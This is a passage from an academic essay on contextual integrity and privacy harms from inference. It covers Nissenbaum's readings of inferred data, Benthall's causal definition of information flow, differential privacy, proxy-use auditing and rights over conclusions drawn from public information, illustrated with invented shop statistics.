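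The analogy also doesn't match the conclusion Nissenbaum draws from it. The law forbids people to *make* bombs, whether or not they hand them to anyone. If inferring a pregnancy were like making a bomb, the inference would be wrong in itself, before any later flow, as the gap reading holds. Nissenbaum concludes only that the later flows and uses need their own evaluation. It is therefore safest to read the analogy as an argument that inferred data doesn't inherit the norms of the data it was inferred from. We can't also use it to settle whether the wrong lies in the inference or in what follows.

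Her two precedents come from personal information itself. One is the Social Security number, which the US government issues to administer pensions and benefits. People had warned for decades that it might become a universal identifier, and on her account, calls to restrict it succeeded once its role in identity fraud became known. The other is telephone metadata, the record of who called whom and when. American law had left it open to investigators. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how the National Security Agency was collecting it, many people demanded limits on what telephone companies pass to the government.

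Social Security numbers and telephone metadata both show that people will accept tighter rules for lower-order data once they understand what it makes possible. The Social Security number is the weaker example, because the harm came mostly from fraudsters who used it to impersonate its owner, which required no inference. It did help with inference in one way, because agencies used it as a common key to match welfare and payroll files. Metadata is a much closer parallel. A list of calls to a cancer clinic reveals something that no one said on the telephone, and that was the reason to restrict the list.

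Neither precedent is likely to work for text. A Social Security number and a call record are narrow, recognisable types of data, so a legislature can name them in a statute. Nobody could draft a similar rule for remarks about traffic, and such a rule would most restrict the people it was supposed to protect, who would no longer be free to make those remarks in public. Engelmann and Nissenbaum later call this sort of reclassification a "stopgap" at most.

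### Which reading the article supports

The 2019 article contains support for all three readings, which may explain why later writers have taken such different things from it.

The strongest passage for the subject-flow reading concerns Facebook. Suppose a norm allows information about sexual orientation to pass from a user to Facebook only if the user explicitly posts it. Nissenbaum holds that, at least at first sight, this norm also prohibits Facebook from learning the same thing from a data broker or through its own analysis. The broker would be the sender in an ordinary flow, but Facebook's own analysis involves no other party. If that analysis still breaks a norm about flows, the inference must itself count as a flow, and the user is its most plausible source. Elsewhere she writes that moves up the chain "may result in the flow of data to parties" whom the norms exclude, though that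 could equally describe flows that occur after the inference.

On a more modest reading of the Facebook passage, the norm might limit what Facebook may learn by any route, so that Facebook could break it without receiving anything from the user. Such a norm would be sensible, and many people would probably endorse it, but it would not govern the passage of information between parties, and the theory as Nissenbaum defines it contains only norms that do. On this interpretation, the example therefore belongs under the gap reading rather than the subject-flow reading.

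The gap reading also finds some support in Nissenbaum's admission that machine learning creates challenges "equally vexing to CI" (contextual integrity). She is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need a parameter for use, although the reason she gives is corporate takeovers. In a footnote, she mentions a project on the "origin" of data, meant for a world in which information type may no longer be a reliable guide. As a remedy, she wants to hold companies to account for "thoughtless derivations", which suggests that a derivation can be wrong before anybody passes it on.

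Gajavalli and colleagues cite this article for the gap reading, but its abstract doesn't support that reading. In the abstract, Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for lower-order data are enough for the higher-order data and states that contextual integrity "has a response to this question". She says the greater challenge comes from signals that have no meaning yet.

Nissenbaum's intended response fits the new-type reading best. In her argument about heart disease, she assumes that the derivation yields an item of a different type, to which the old norms don't automatically apply. Her summary of the whole argument concerns "subsequent" flows and uses, meaning those after the inference. Contextual integrity already sorts information by type, so it can accommodate a new one unchanged. The subject-flow reading depends mainly on the Facebook example, and she never identifies the user as the sender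 of the inferred orientation. The passages that favour the gap reading are mostly concessions about scale, speed and missing tools.

The new-type reading fits the Target case fairly well too. Somebody in marketing receives the score that Pole's model produces. Nissenbaum identifies senders and recipients by the capacity in which they act, so a statistician and a marketing manager may count as separate parties even though one company employs both. The score then has a sender, a recipient and a data subject, and an analyst can ask on what terms it passed. If Pole had looked at a neighbour's score out of curiosity and told nobody, there would be no such flow. Many people would still think he had done something wrong, but only the article's word "uses" lets the new-type reading cover what he did. Because a rule about uses is not about flows, the reading that best suits the text relies here on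 something outside the five parameters.

### Data primitives

The greater challenge comes from what Nissenbaum calls data primitives. These are traces that machines register before anyone has interpreted them, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a motion sensor reading, or a pair of satellite coordinates. She compares them to a dent in wet sand, which stays the same while each observer adds meaning to it. A walker who comes closer sees a footprint, probably a man's. A skilled tracker might see that he was running or had a limp, and someone who had followed the news might recognise the print of an escaped prisoner.

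A click acquires its meaning in similar steps. The operating system registers a pulse. Software interprets it as a click, then as a click in a browser, then as a click on a particular website. It finally becomes an order for shoes or a search for "syphilis" on a medical site. People have firm views about who should learn of the search but none about the pulse, because an event described only as a pulse means nothing to them.

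Contextual integrity can't assess the pulse, because a norm has to specify an information type that the people in a context recognise, such as "address" or "diagnosis", and a pulse has no such type. The theory's fine distinctions come from meaningful roles and types, so it cannot judge a signal that lacks them. In the 2025 slides, Nissenbaum still lists five parameters and writes, "We cannot avoid semantics".

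Nissenbaum argues that the rival theories, which define privacy as secrecy or as control, only postpone the difficulty. If privacy is secrecy, one can withhold the signals. But no one defends a right to withhold every signal in all circumstances, so an advocate of secrecy must explain which signals deserve protection, and the explanation will refer to what they reveal. If privacy is control, one can ask for consent, but a person who agrees to share something without understanding what it signifies has not really chosen.

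Nissenbaum describes a manufacturer of lighting and heating controls for large buildings who insisted that the system raised no privacy issues because it handled only temperature, light and movement. Yet someone could infer from those readings how many people were in a room, and could infer more by combining them with a list of which employee had which office. Another project used machine learning on smartphone signals to predict whether the owner had an impulse control disorder. In such cases, the designer may not know when building the device what others could later infer from its data.

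Location shows how primitives can mislead people who make choices about them. A user may refuse to let an app record satellite coordinates, but the app's operator may still infer from other data that the user is in a hospital. Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin found that people are more attuned to whether a flow is appropriate when the description names a place, such as a hospital or a shopping mall, than when it gives coordinates, although the coordinates are more precise.

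The writer and readers of the Reddit comment "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn" understood it before any model processed it, so it is not a data primitive. A language model converts the words into numbers, but that doesn't remove their meaning, and an analyst can identify the comment's information type without waiting for a machine to interpret it. The difficulty that Nissenbaum considers the most serious for her theory is therefore largely absent when a language model reads ordinary text. The model still infers one meaningful type of information from another, but she thinks the theory has an answer for that step.

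Text does carry some signals that its writer never thinks of as information, such as habitual spelling mistakes, preferred punctuation and posting times. If a model infers someone's age or native language from such habits, its evidence is rather like the dent in the sand. The writer of the traffic complaint could have reread it and noticed the clue, but few people could notice the clues in their own punctuation.

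### Her closing principles, applied to text

Nissenbaum ends without firm recommendations. She once thought that analysts could protect privacy well enough by comparing each flow with its norms, case by case, but she now considers the scale of data processing too great for that. She instead offers some general principles, one of which restates her main argument that norms do not stay constant as data moves up or down the chain. This principle also applies to text, unchanged. A home city inferred from a comment does not become public just because the comment is public.

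She also asks for transparency, or "no unpleasant surprises", which means that companies should open to inspection any practice that turns lower-order data into higher-order data, especially where the two fall under different norms. Her example is a company that derives the location of someone's home from satellite traces. That company, like Target, runs a fixed procedure with a known output, so it can easily disclose what it infers. So could an employer that runs every applicant's old posts through a language model to find out where they live. But the company that supplies the model can't list in advance everything its customers will ask the model to infer, and Nissenbaum leaves open what inspection should involve.

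In Nissenbaum's account, accountability requires companies to explain the outcomes of their processing in terms that people can understand and act on, and to answer for derivations that defy norms, single people out or endanger purposes such as democratic elections. It is easier to get a plain-English explanation from a language model than from Pole's score, but that explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. Holding someone answerable for a derivation works best when an organisation keeps or acts on the result. It does little to constrain a private person who runs a model at home out of curiosity.

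Nissenbaum would also place the burden of proof on those who process the data. They would have to show that the results serve more than their own ends, meet the expectations of individuals and society, and do no harm, including to people the system misclassifies. Good intentions would not be enough. For text, this is probably the most useful of her principles because it doesn't require anyone to predict each inference. An employer who wanted to use an applicant's inferred home city would have to justify using it, and the applicant wouldn't have to prove that information had flowed.

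The burden may not work this way in court. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis predicts that neutral judges applying the theory would tend to favour corporations. The theory requires complicated arguments about social norms and purposes, and a company with money and long experience of litigation will usually make them better than an individual can. His example is a search engine that shares a person's search history. A library that shared a reader's borrowing record would probably breach its norms, but the search company might persuade a court that sharing serves the user's research.

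Diamantis doesn't claim that other theories would do better. Putting the burden of proof on the company would at least mean that it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, but the effect depends largely on what the company must prove. An employer could easily gather evidence that local staff stay longer in their jobs, while an applicant whom the model wrongly placed in another city might never learn why they were rejected.

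## 2017 to 2024: defining flow by cause and evidence

The project on the "origin" of data that Nissenbaum mentioned in her 2019 footnote grew out of a problem with information types. *Origin Privacy*, by Nissenbaum, Benthall and colleagues, begins with unexpected correlations. People who buy carbon monoxide monitors tend to pay their credit card bills, while people who buy chrome-skull accessories for their cars tend not to. If a rule forbids people to share anything that could reveal a sensitive fact, each newly discovered correlation extends the rule to more data. Eventually sharing any data at all might break the rule, which the paper calls "an unworkable notion of privacy".

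They propose to restrict data by its origin and provenance instead (where it came from and what happened to it on the way). They present this as a departure from earlier work on contextual integrity, which sorted information by type, topic or subject. The project also led Benthall to a new definition of flow, which is the most rigorous form of the subject-flow reading.

### Rules about where data came from

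Benthall finds rules of this kind in existing law. HIPAA defines psychotherapy notes partly by how they come about, as notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse a counselling conversation and keeps apart from the rest of the patient's record. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, treats a photograph of a face as biometric data only after "specific technical processing" that lets someone identify the person. Images from a camera that counts people in an office to adjust the heating are therefore not biometric data until someone matches them against a database of named faces.

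The building's operator knows whether it has run that match. It can much less easily tell whether an image "relates to" an identifiable person, which is the GDPR's general test for personal data. An outsider who knows that a certain tenant arrives at seven every morning could identify the person in the image, and the operator cannot find out who knows such things.

Rules like the one for biometric data fit the new-type reading because they create a category for the data that a particular operation produces. A legislature could create a similar category for scores that a model computes from shopping records, without deciding whether the customer sent anything.

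Other origin rules leave inferences untouched. Suppose a shop runs a baby registry, where customers enter their due dates, and bars its marketing staff from anything that comes out of the registry. Benthall proves that a designer can guarantee such a separation if the system meets a few conditions. Let S_H be the protected input (the registry), S_L the unprotected input (the till records) and A_L the output that marketing sees. The guarantee, which computer scientists call noninterference, is

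A_L ⊥ S_H | S_L

In words, anyone who already has the till records learns nothing more about the registry from what marketing sees. But marketing can still guess at pregnancies from the till records. Preventing that requires the stronger condition A_L ⊥ S_H, under which the output reveals nothing about the registry at all. Benthall can prove this only by also assuming that nothing in the outside world connects the two inputs. Here pregnancy connects them, however the program is written.

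The shop could try naming pregnancy itself as the protected origin. Benthall's definition permits this because the origin of data includes every process that caused it, even indirectly and outside the computer system. The till records would then have pregnancy among their origins, but so would records of a cancelled ski trip or a changed coffee order, and the rule would again extend to all data.

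### Situated information flow

Benthall's definition of flow combines two older ideas. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a message carries information about anything a suitably equipped observer could learn from it. Such learning depends on nomic associations, Dretske's term for law-like regularities between the message and other events. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to represent which events cause which.

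Pearl's representation is a Bayesian network, a pair (G, Pr). G is a directed acyclic graph. It has one point for each uncertain quantity X, and following its arrows never leads back to the starting point. Pr gives each X a conditional probability distribution Pr(X | Pa(X)), where Pa(X) stands for the parents of X, the quantities whose arrows lead directly to it. Benthall adopts the causal interpretation, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first may directly influence the second.

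A situated information flow is any causal flow which, "by virtue of its place in a larger causal structure, has nomic associations". Benthall measures the strength of an association by mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another on average:

I(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and it equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

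For a shop's customer, let P be whether she is pregnant, L whether she buys unscented lotion and V whether she buys vitamins, with arrows from P to L and from P to V. Buying lotion then carries information about pregnancy because pregnancy influences who buys it. If the shop instead posts free bottles of the same lotion to customers picked at random, owning one reveals nothing about pregnancy, because pregnancy did not influence who received it. Pearl calls this an intervention, in which someone sets the value of a quantity from outside and so cuts the arrows that led to it.

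What an observer learns from a purchase also depends on what they already know. A midwife who has examined the customer learns nothing new about whether she is pregnant from the lotion, and neither does a cashier who has never heard that pregnant women buy it.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant, that 50% of pregnant customers and 5% of the others buy unscented lotion, and that 60% of pregnant customers and 10% of the others buy vitamins. Suppose also that, among customers with the same pregnancy status, buying one product makes buying the other neither more nor less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who buys lotion is pregnant is

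(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.010 / 0.059 ≈ 17%

and for someone who buys both products it is

(0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0060 / 0.0109 ≈ 55%.

The same figures for 10,000 customers are easier to picture.

| Customers | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Share who are pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Buy lotion | 100 | 490 | 17% |
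| Buy lotion and vitamins | 60 | 49 | 55% |
| Buy neither | 40 | 8,379 | 0.5% |

A 55 per cent chance that a customer is pregnant may be too low to say that her pregnancy has flowed to the shop, even though she is more likely pregnant than not. The shop is far less certain than it was before she bought anything, when it could have assumed that she wasn't pregnant and been right 98 times in 100. If it now assumes that she is, it will be wrong 45 times in 100. The shop has good reason to send her a coupon for nappies, but it can hardly claim to know that she is pregnant.

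A stricter standard would require the evidence to be reliable. Bremer and Cohnitz (2002) impose this requirement in *Information Flow and Situation Semantics*, a set of lecture slides on theories in Dretske's tradition. They add that even a causal link might not be enough where the connection is loose. By that standard, the two purchases would not carry the information that she is pregnant, either separately or together.

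Benthall's definition has no threshold for how strong the statistical association must be. The lotion record depends on pregnancy and is statistically associated with it, so a situated information flow has occurred once the record reaches the shop. With these figures, the mutual information is about 0.02 bits, out of the 0.14 bits needed on average to determine whether a customer is pregnant. Customers who buy neither product also reveal some information, since their probability of being pregnant falls from 2% to 0.5%.

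So the flow happens at the till. When an analyst later computes a pregnancy score, the score cannot contain more information about this customer's pregnancy than her purchases did. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Benthall uses: if X affects Z only through Y, then I(X, Y) ≥ I(X, Z). *Privacy* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) tries to define privacy in terms of information theory, and it builds the same point into its definition of a message's content, which is the most information that anyone could derive from the message by any computation.

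This supports only half of the subject-flow reading. Some information about the pregnancy passed from the customer to the shop, and she can reasonably be considered its sender. But the inference was a separate, later step that the shop carried out on a record it already had.

A defender might reply that the information a record carries depends on the observer, and that the shop became a different observer when its analyst found the pattern. Suppose the shop had stored the purchases for two years by then. If information flows only when the shop is able to learn it, information about the pregnancy flowed on the day of the discovery, although the customer sent nothing that day. If it is enough that somebody could in principle have learned it, the information flowed two years earlier, before anyone at the shop knew enough to infer a pregnancy from lotion purchases.

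Benthall's dissertation mostly dates the flow to the purchase. He models the associations that actually exist, regardless of who has discovered them, but notes that they threaten privacy only if an attacker knows them. He leaves for future work the case of an observer who learns associations from the data a system takes in, as a shop does when it studies its own customers.

### Evidence from a common cause

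The shop example is favourable to the subject-flow reading because the customer's condition causes her purchases. Often the evidence has a different source.

In Benthall's example, a teacher privately tells each student how they ranked in a test. Eve learns that she came first, so she also knows that Bob was told he came second at best. In the network, arrows lead from the test results to each student's message, and no arrow joins Eve's message to Bob's. If the teacher had given Bob the wrong rank by mistake, Eve's message would have been the same. Benthall concludes that "information flow" is ambiguous. No causal flow ran from Bob's message to Eve, but the flow from the results to Eve is associated with Bob's message.

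Contextual integrity can handle this case by naming the teacher as the sender. But the subject-flow reading needs Bob to be the sender, and Bob contributed only his test paper, which the teacher was supposed to mark.

Ziller and colleagues still name the subject as the source. If someone says "I am an identical twin", the listener learns something about the sex and genes of a sibling who said nothing. Ziller and colleagues say this information flows implicitly from the sibling to the listener, through data that belongs to the sibling but that the speaker controls. Under a causal test, the sibling is not the source, because the twins' genes have a common origin and neither twin's genes caused the other's. Altering the sibling's genes today would not change what the speaker says. Bremer and Cohnitz do not expect informational and causal tests to agree, because they maintain that informational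 dependence isn't causal and need not follow the direction of causation.

If defenders of the subject-flow reading require the flow to follow causes, the subject is sometimes not its source. If they let it follow associations, the subject can always be its source, but "source" then means little more than "person the information is about", which the theory already includes as the data subject.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, give an example in which a distinction based on causation seems odd. Ada and her son Byron may each give a health survey their status for a genetic disease. Ada's genes help to cause Byron's, so Byron's answer is evidence about Ada that comes indirectly from her. Ada's answer is equally good evidence about Byron, but nothing about Byron caused it. If their answers reached an insurer, Byron would have as much reason to object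 as his mother, despite this causal difference.

Many people start taking the vitamins when they hope to conceive, and that hope helps to cause both the purchase and the pregnancy. A network with no arrow from pregnancy to vitamins could therefore produce exactly the same shop statistics, and an analyst who sees only sales records may not be able to tell which network is right. *How else can we define Information Flow* proves a related limit: any measure that uses only passively observed data and is guaranteed to trace a path for the information will sometimes report a flow along a connection that had no causal influence.

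### Other people's data and the smoker

The figures of 50% and 5% came from earlier customers, not from the new one. Situated information flow explains this well. Her purchase carries information because the pattern is part of the shop's background knowledge, just as the phrase "hook turn" carries information for a reader who knows Melbourne. Her record can therefore reveal more than she could have put into it.

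The account works less well for someone who never provides a record. If Ada joins the survey and Byron refuses, an insurer that obtains Ada's result can revise its estimate for Byron without receiving anything from him. Byron might call that a loss of privacy, but under a causal definition no flow started with him.

Differential privacy was designed with a similar problem in mind, and it draws the line in a precise place. It is a guarantee for anyone who publishes results computed from a database. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, which Benthall wrote with Rachel Cummings, gives the standard definition. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of databases X and X′ that differ in a single entry, and every set S of possible results,

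Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

The algorithm achieves this by adding random noise. δ is usually zero or extremely small. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one person's entry can make a given result at most about 11% more likely. Benthall and Cummings report that practitioners now prefer ε values between 1 and 8. At ε = 8, the same change can make a result nearly 3,000 times more likely, so describing an algorithm as "differentially private" says very little about how well it protects privacy unless ε is also given.

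The guarantee limits how much a person's entry can affect the published result, but not what a reader can learn about that person. Tschantz and colleagues explain this as the difference between causation and association. Differential privacy bounds how much the result would change if someone intervened to change only Ada's entry. But a change in Ada's genes could also change Byron's, which would alter both entries and could double the effect. They borrow the computer scientist Frank McSherry's distinction that differential privacy protects secrets *from* you, meaning the data you hand over, but not all secrets *about* you.

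In the usual example, medical researchers use differential privacy to publish a finding that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer reads it and raises the premium of a man it knows to smoke. He would pay more whether or not he took part in the study, because his data would have made almost no difference to the finding. Differential privacy therefore doesn't count the increase as a breach.

This is deliberate, since a guarantee that ruled out such conclusions would also rule out most medical research. The project slides *Accountable Information Use* acknowledge that differential privacy "Allows Gaydar-like studies", presumably studies of how to infer people's sexual orientation from other information about them. They add that the guarantee is still enough to encourage people to participate, because the researchers will release results whether or not any one person takes part. That is a good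 reason to join a study, but it does little for someone whom a stranger identifies as gay using the results.

Under Benthall's definition, the insurer has received a flow from the smoker only if he told it that he smokes, perhaps on an application form. The form is associated with a future cancer because smoking influences both. But the cancer doesn't exist yet and may never exist, so it can't have caused what he wrote. A pregnant customer already had the condition that the shop inferred, whereas it would be very strange to describe the smoker's possible cancer as something he sent the insurer.

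As Benthall and Cummings describe it, contextual integrity also has trouble with the study, because it assumes one data subject and one item of information that arrives either whole or not at all. They call this a "conduit metaphor", following the linguist Michael Reddy, and ask who the data subject is when a company hands over a model trained on data from thousands of people. They propose a sixth parameter, the transmission property, which describes in technical terms what someone did to the information before it was sent. Examples are "with Gaussian noise added" and "using public-key encryption".

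They test the proposal on the US census. The Census Bureau must publish population counts accurate enough for redrawing electoral districts without letting anyone identify individuals from them. The Bureau protected people by swapping individuals or their characteristics between records until 2020, when it switched to differential privacy. The five original parameters have the same values under both methods, so an analyst needs the sixth to tell the two flows apart.

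The new parameter describes the study's publication well, but it does not address the insurer's conduct. Publishing a differentially private finding is appropriate, and the man may have been obliged to disclose that he smokes. Benthall and Cummings count inferences about people who share relevant characteristics among the motivations for tools like differential privacy, but a differentially private study can still reveal a finding that applies to all smokers. Anyone who objects to the higher premium must object to how the insurer used the finding, and a flow-based definition does not help them explain why.

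### If almost any evidence is a flow

Critics can fairly complain that Benthall's definition counts too many things as information flows. Under it, both buying lotion and not buying it are flows. A single receipt would involve separate flows of information about its owner's pregnancy, income, religion and chances of paying a credit card bill, each with its own information type.

The best reply is that a flow isn't in itself a violation, and most of these flows would bother no one. A person who walks into a pharmacy gives the other customers some evidence about their health, but nobody considers that a breach of privacy.

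This keeps the definition from being absurd but leaves the analyst with a lot of work, because there is now no limit to the flows to be mapped. Many of those flows would also have no entrenched norm to compare them with.

A threshold would shorten the list. Benthall offers a looser version of noninterference that permits some leakage, so long as the mutual information stays below a chosen ε:

I(A_L, S_H | S_L) ≤ ε

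But mutual information is an average over everyone, and privacy losses are often concentrated in a few people. Suppose one customer in 10,000 at the invented shop buys a product that only pregnant women buy. The purchase proves that she is pregnant, but the product's mutual information with pregnancy is only about 0.0006 bits, a fortieth of the figure for lotion, so a threshold that flagged lotion could easily miss this product.

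### If nobody sent it

Another objection concerns the transmission principle. The pregnant customer agreed to buy lotion, but she made no decision about disclosing her pregnancy that could be subject to a condition such as consent or confidentiality.

Defenders can answer that the theory never required such a decision. In Nissenbaum's street-camera example, the passers-by only walk, yet reciprocity is still a condition on who sees them. Ziller and colleagues call a flow "implicit" when it occurs without a decision by the person whose data it contains. One of their examples is a unanimous secret ballot, whose result reveals how everyone voted.

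Benthall also shows how a transmission principle could be defined by causes, without identifying who sent the information. In one of his specifications, any unrestricted output that descends from a person's identifiable information must also descend from that person's disclosure agreement. A pregnancy score descends from the customer's purchases, so it could leave the system only if she had agreed to its disclosure.

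Applied literally, this would also require an agreement from every earlier customer, since the score derives in part from the records that revealed the pattern. Differential privacy suggests that a sensible rule could waive those agreements if the shop learned the pattern with a small ε, because no single earlier customer would have affected it much. The shop would then need an agreement only from the customer who receives the score, as most people would expect.

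I think this combination is the best the causal approach can offer, but it governs only what leaves the system. If the shop calculates the score, acts on it and keeps it to itself, there is no output to restrict. A condition could instead be placed on the purchases themselves, allowing the shop to receive the record of the lotion but not the evidence about pregnancy. Because the two arrive as one record, the shop could comply only by not drawing the conclusion or not acting on it, so the condition would restrict inference or use.

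Benthall's later work doesn't argue for the subject-flow reading either. *Regulatory CI*, by Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla, defines a flow in the ordinary way, as a transfer from a sender to a receiver. It proposes that regulators use Bayesian networks and game theory to predict how flows affect the purposes of a context. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that obtained data on 87 million Facebook users, partly through an app that collected information about its users' friends. The Trump campaign used the data to build profiles of voters' personalities. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla want a model that traces how such flows end in the covert manipulation of voters. Their causal model shows the effects of a flow, and it works whether or not the personality profiles count as something the voters sent.

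### Three implications for policy

Benthall, in *Situated Information Flow Theory*, his 2019 statement of the idea, draws three conclusions for regulators.

First, restrictions on data transfers are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on information flow. An auditor can check from a log whether till records reached the marketing department. To check whether "information about pregnancy" reached it, the auditor would need to know everything the records are associated with. But a rule against transferring the records would block those that marketing needs to work out how much lotion to order, along with those that reveal who is pregnant.

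Benthall also argues that an information category must be defined for a particular class of observers, based on what they can reasonably be expected to know. The hook-turn comment, for example, would belong to different categories for different readers. This approach is sensible for human observers, whose knowledge is limited in fairly predictable ways, but it is much harder to apply when any reader can ask a language model about the comment. If the law counted the model's knowledge as the reader's own, very few remarks about traffic would be categorized as only about traffic.

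Benthall's third conclusion is that companies know more about the causal structure than individuals do. The meaning of data is ambiguous when that structure is uncertain, and companies reduce the uncertainty by collecting data from many people. He gives this imbalance as one reason why data processors are opaque and difficult to regulate. It also weakens consent as a transmission principle, because the customer can read her own receipt but has no way to find out that half of the shop's pregnant customers bought the same lotion.

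## 2011 to 2026: rules on use and on the making of inferences

If a shop computes a pregnancy score and acts on it without telling anyone, there is no later flow for a norm to restrict. Supporters of the gap reading would instead regulate how the shop uses information or whether it may make the inference at all.

### A sixth parameter

The most modest proposal from within the theory was to add use to contextual integrity's five parameters. Datta (2018) urged Nissenbaum to do this in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, drawing on his group's attempt to translate all of HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act into logic. The structure of both laws largely followed the theory's description of flows, but both also restricted the use of personal information to specific purposes, which he describes as "beyond CI flow norms".

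Some purpose limits fit the existing theory well enough. HIPAA lets a hospital give the police a patient's health information so they can identify him, if he has admitted taking part in a violent crime that the hospital believes may have seriously harmed the victim. That purpose is a condition on a disclosure, so it can count as part of the transmission principle. But if the hospital searches its own records to decide which patients to advertise to, it discloses nothing, so there is no transmission for a condition to apply to.

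Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that company takeovers had made her "increasingly persuaded" by Datta. Suppose a fitness-tracking company promises never to send its records to insurers, and then an insurer buys the company. The records can stay on the same servers, so nobody has broken the promise. A rule against using the records to set premiums would still bind the new owner.

She had some reason to hesitate, because if the law controlled only use, companies could argue that they should be free to collect whatever they liked. She asked in the title of an unpublished 2017 paper whether privacy must "give way to use regulation". Datta's proposal avoids this danger because it keeps the existing five parameters and adds a sixth.

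A sixth parameter may not be enough, because each parameter describes a flow, and a norm with a use parameter still needs a flow to apply to. The shop received its customer's purchase records in order to sell her things, and one could argue that predicting a pregnancy breaks the terms on which it received them. The hook-turn comment is a harder case, because its writer posted it for anyone to read and nobody specified a use. The alternative is to restrict use by anyone who holds the information, regardless of how they got it. This would cover both cases, but a theory that included such a restriction could no longer define privacy simply as appropriate flow.

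### How a program can use an attribute it doesn't have

A rule against using pregnancy to choose who gets a coupon looks easy to obey if the shop's database has no field called "pregnancy". Datta and several colleagues addressed this in 2017 with an idea they called use privacy. A program can use a protected attribute indirectly, through a proxy, which is some other information that meets two conditions:

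- It is strongly associated with the protected attribute.
- It causally affects the program's output.

The invented shop from the previous section shows why both conditions matter. It has 10,000 customers, of whom 200 are pregnant. Of the 109 customers who buy both unscented lotion and vitamins, 60 are pregnant. The shop could use any of three programs to choose who gets a coupon for nappies.

| The program sends coupons to | Association with pregnancy | Effect on who gets a coupon | Proxy use |
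|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who buys both products | Strong: 55% of buyers are pregnant, against 2% of all customers | Yes | Yes |
| Customers it picks at random, although it also records who buys both products | Strong, for the recorded purchases | None | No |
| Everyone who shops on a Tuesday, if pregnant customers shop then as often as others | None | Yes | No |

An auditor tests the second condition by replacing the information with a randomly chosen value and checking whether the output changes. If the auditor gave each of the 109 customers who receive a coupon from the first program a random customer's purchases, about 108 of them would lose the coupon. The same replacement would not change the second program's choices.

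The second condition makes this approach more practical than Benthall's definition of flow, because an auditor checking for use privacy can ignore any association that affects no decision. Under Benthall's definition, a receipt carries information about its owner's pregnancy, income and religion as soon as it reaches the shop.

Many harmless programs still come close to meeting both conditions. Suppose the shop sends a vitamin coupon to everyone who buys vitamins. With the same figures, that is 1,100 customers, of whom 120 (11%) are pregnant. Vitamin buyers are therefore five times as likely to be pregnant as customers in general, although the shop probably just wants to sell more vitamins. Datta requires a "strong predictor", but somebody has to decide whether 11% is strong enough.

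Proxy use is sometimes acceptable. Datta's slides describe the concern as indirect use "outside of expected context". A maternity clinic could use the same purchases to decide whom to remind about an appointment, and its patients might well expect it to. So an auditor needs the norms of a context to decide which uses are objectionable. Datta lists a normative theory of use privacy among the open problems.

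Even so, proxy use is the best evidence that an account of flows leaves something out. The program can send the coupon and delete its calculations, so that a customer's pregnancy affects how the shop treats her without anyone being told about it. An AI agent can likewise act on an attribute that it never states.

The test has practical limits. To measure the association, an auditor needs to know which customers are actually pregnant, so checking for the use of sensitive information requires some of that information. The auditor must also name the attribute in advance, so the test cannot be applied if a program learns to charge certain customers more without forming any recognisable category.

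### An inference that nobody acts on

Suppose the shop computes pregnancy scores for all its customers, then cancels the coupon campaign and leaves the scores in a file. The scores are strongly associated with pregnancy, but they don't affect any decision. If only coupons count as output, the shop has not engaged in proxy use, and a rule against proxy use would not stop it from keeping a list of its probably pregnant customers indefinitely.

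An auditor could instead count the score itself as the output. The purchases affect the score and predict pregnancy, so the shop would have used pregnancy by proxy as soon as it computed the score. Whether the definition is met therefore depends on where the auditor takes the program to end. A legislator writing a rule on use would have to choose an endpoint, and choosing the score would turn the rule into one on making inferences.

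The broader choice could be a sensible precaution, since someone might later steal the file, a new manager might revive the campaign, or another company might buy the shop. A person who thinks a forgotten score is harmless in itself could support a ban for these reasons without accepting the gap reading. In its strongest form, the gap reading holds that the shop wrongs the customer by drawing the conclusion, whatever happens next.

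### Whether drawing a conclusion can infringe a right

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, defend something close to that claim. They begin with Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland. Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone a subscribed Twitter user followed and alerted the user if someone seemed to be struggling. It did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans said privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. After a petition and widespread anger, the charity withdrew Radar nine days after launch.

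In 1975, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had already provided the argument for Samaritans' position. She held that people who make something public, even by accident, waive their right to privacy over it. Rumbold and Wilson think this commits her to saying that they also waive their right to privacy over whatever others can infer from it.

They reply that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. If you give a neighbour the key to your garden so that he can water the flowers, he can reach your swimming pool, but you haven't given him permission to swim. Similarly, someone who intentionally publishes one fact keeps their right over a further fact that they didn't know others could infer.

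Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that she wants to keep private. She posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs for research, unaware that it reveals the disorder. Brian, a researcher, works out the diagnosis and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson conclude that he has violated her right to privacy.

Radar sent its conclusions to its users as alerts, and Brian took his to the press. One can object to those flows under the new-type reading, so neither case is a clear test of the gap reading. Rumbold and Wilson provide a better test with a variation in which Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her condition from the stories she tells. They accept that Holmes infringes her right if he makes any effort to deduce it, even if he keeps the answer to himself.

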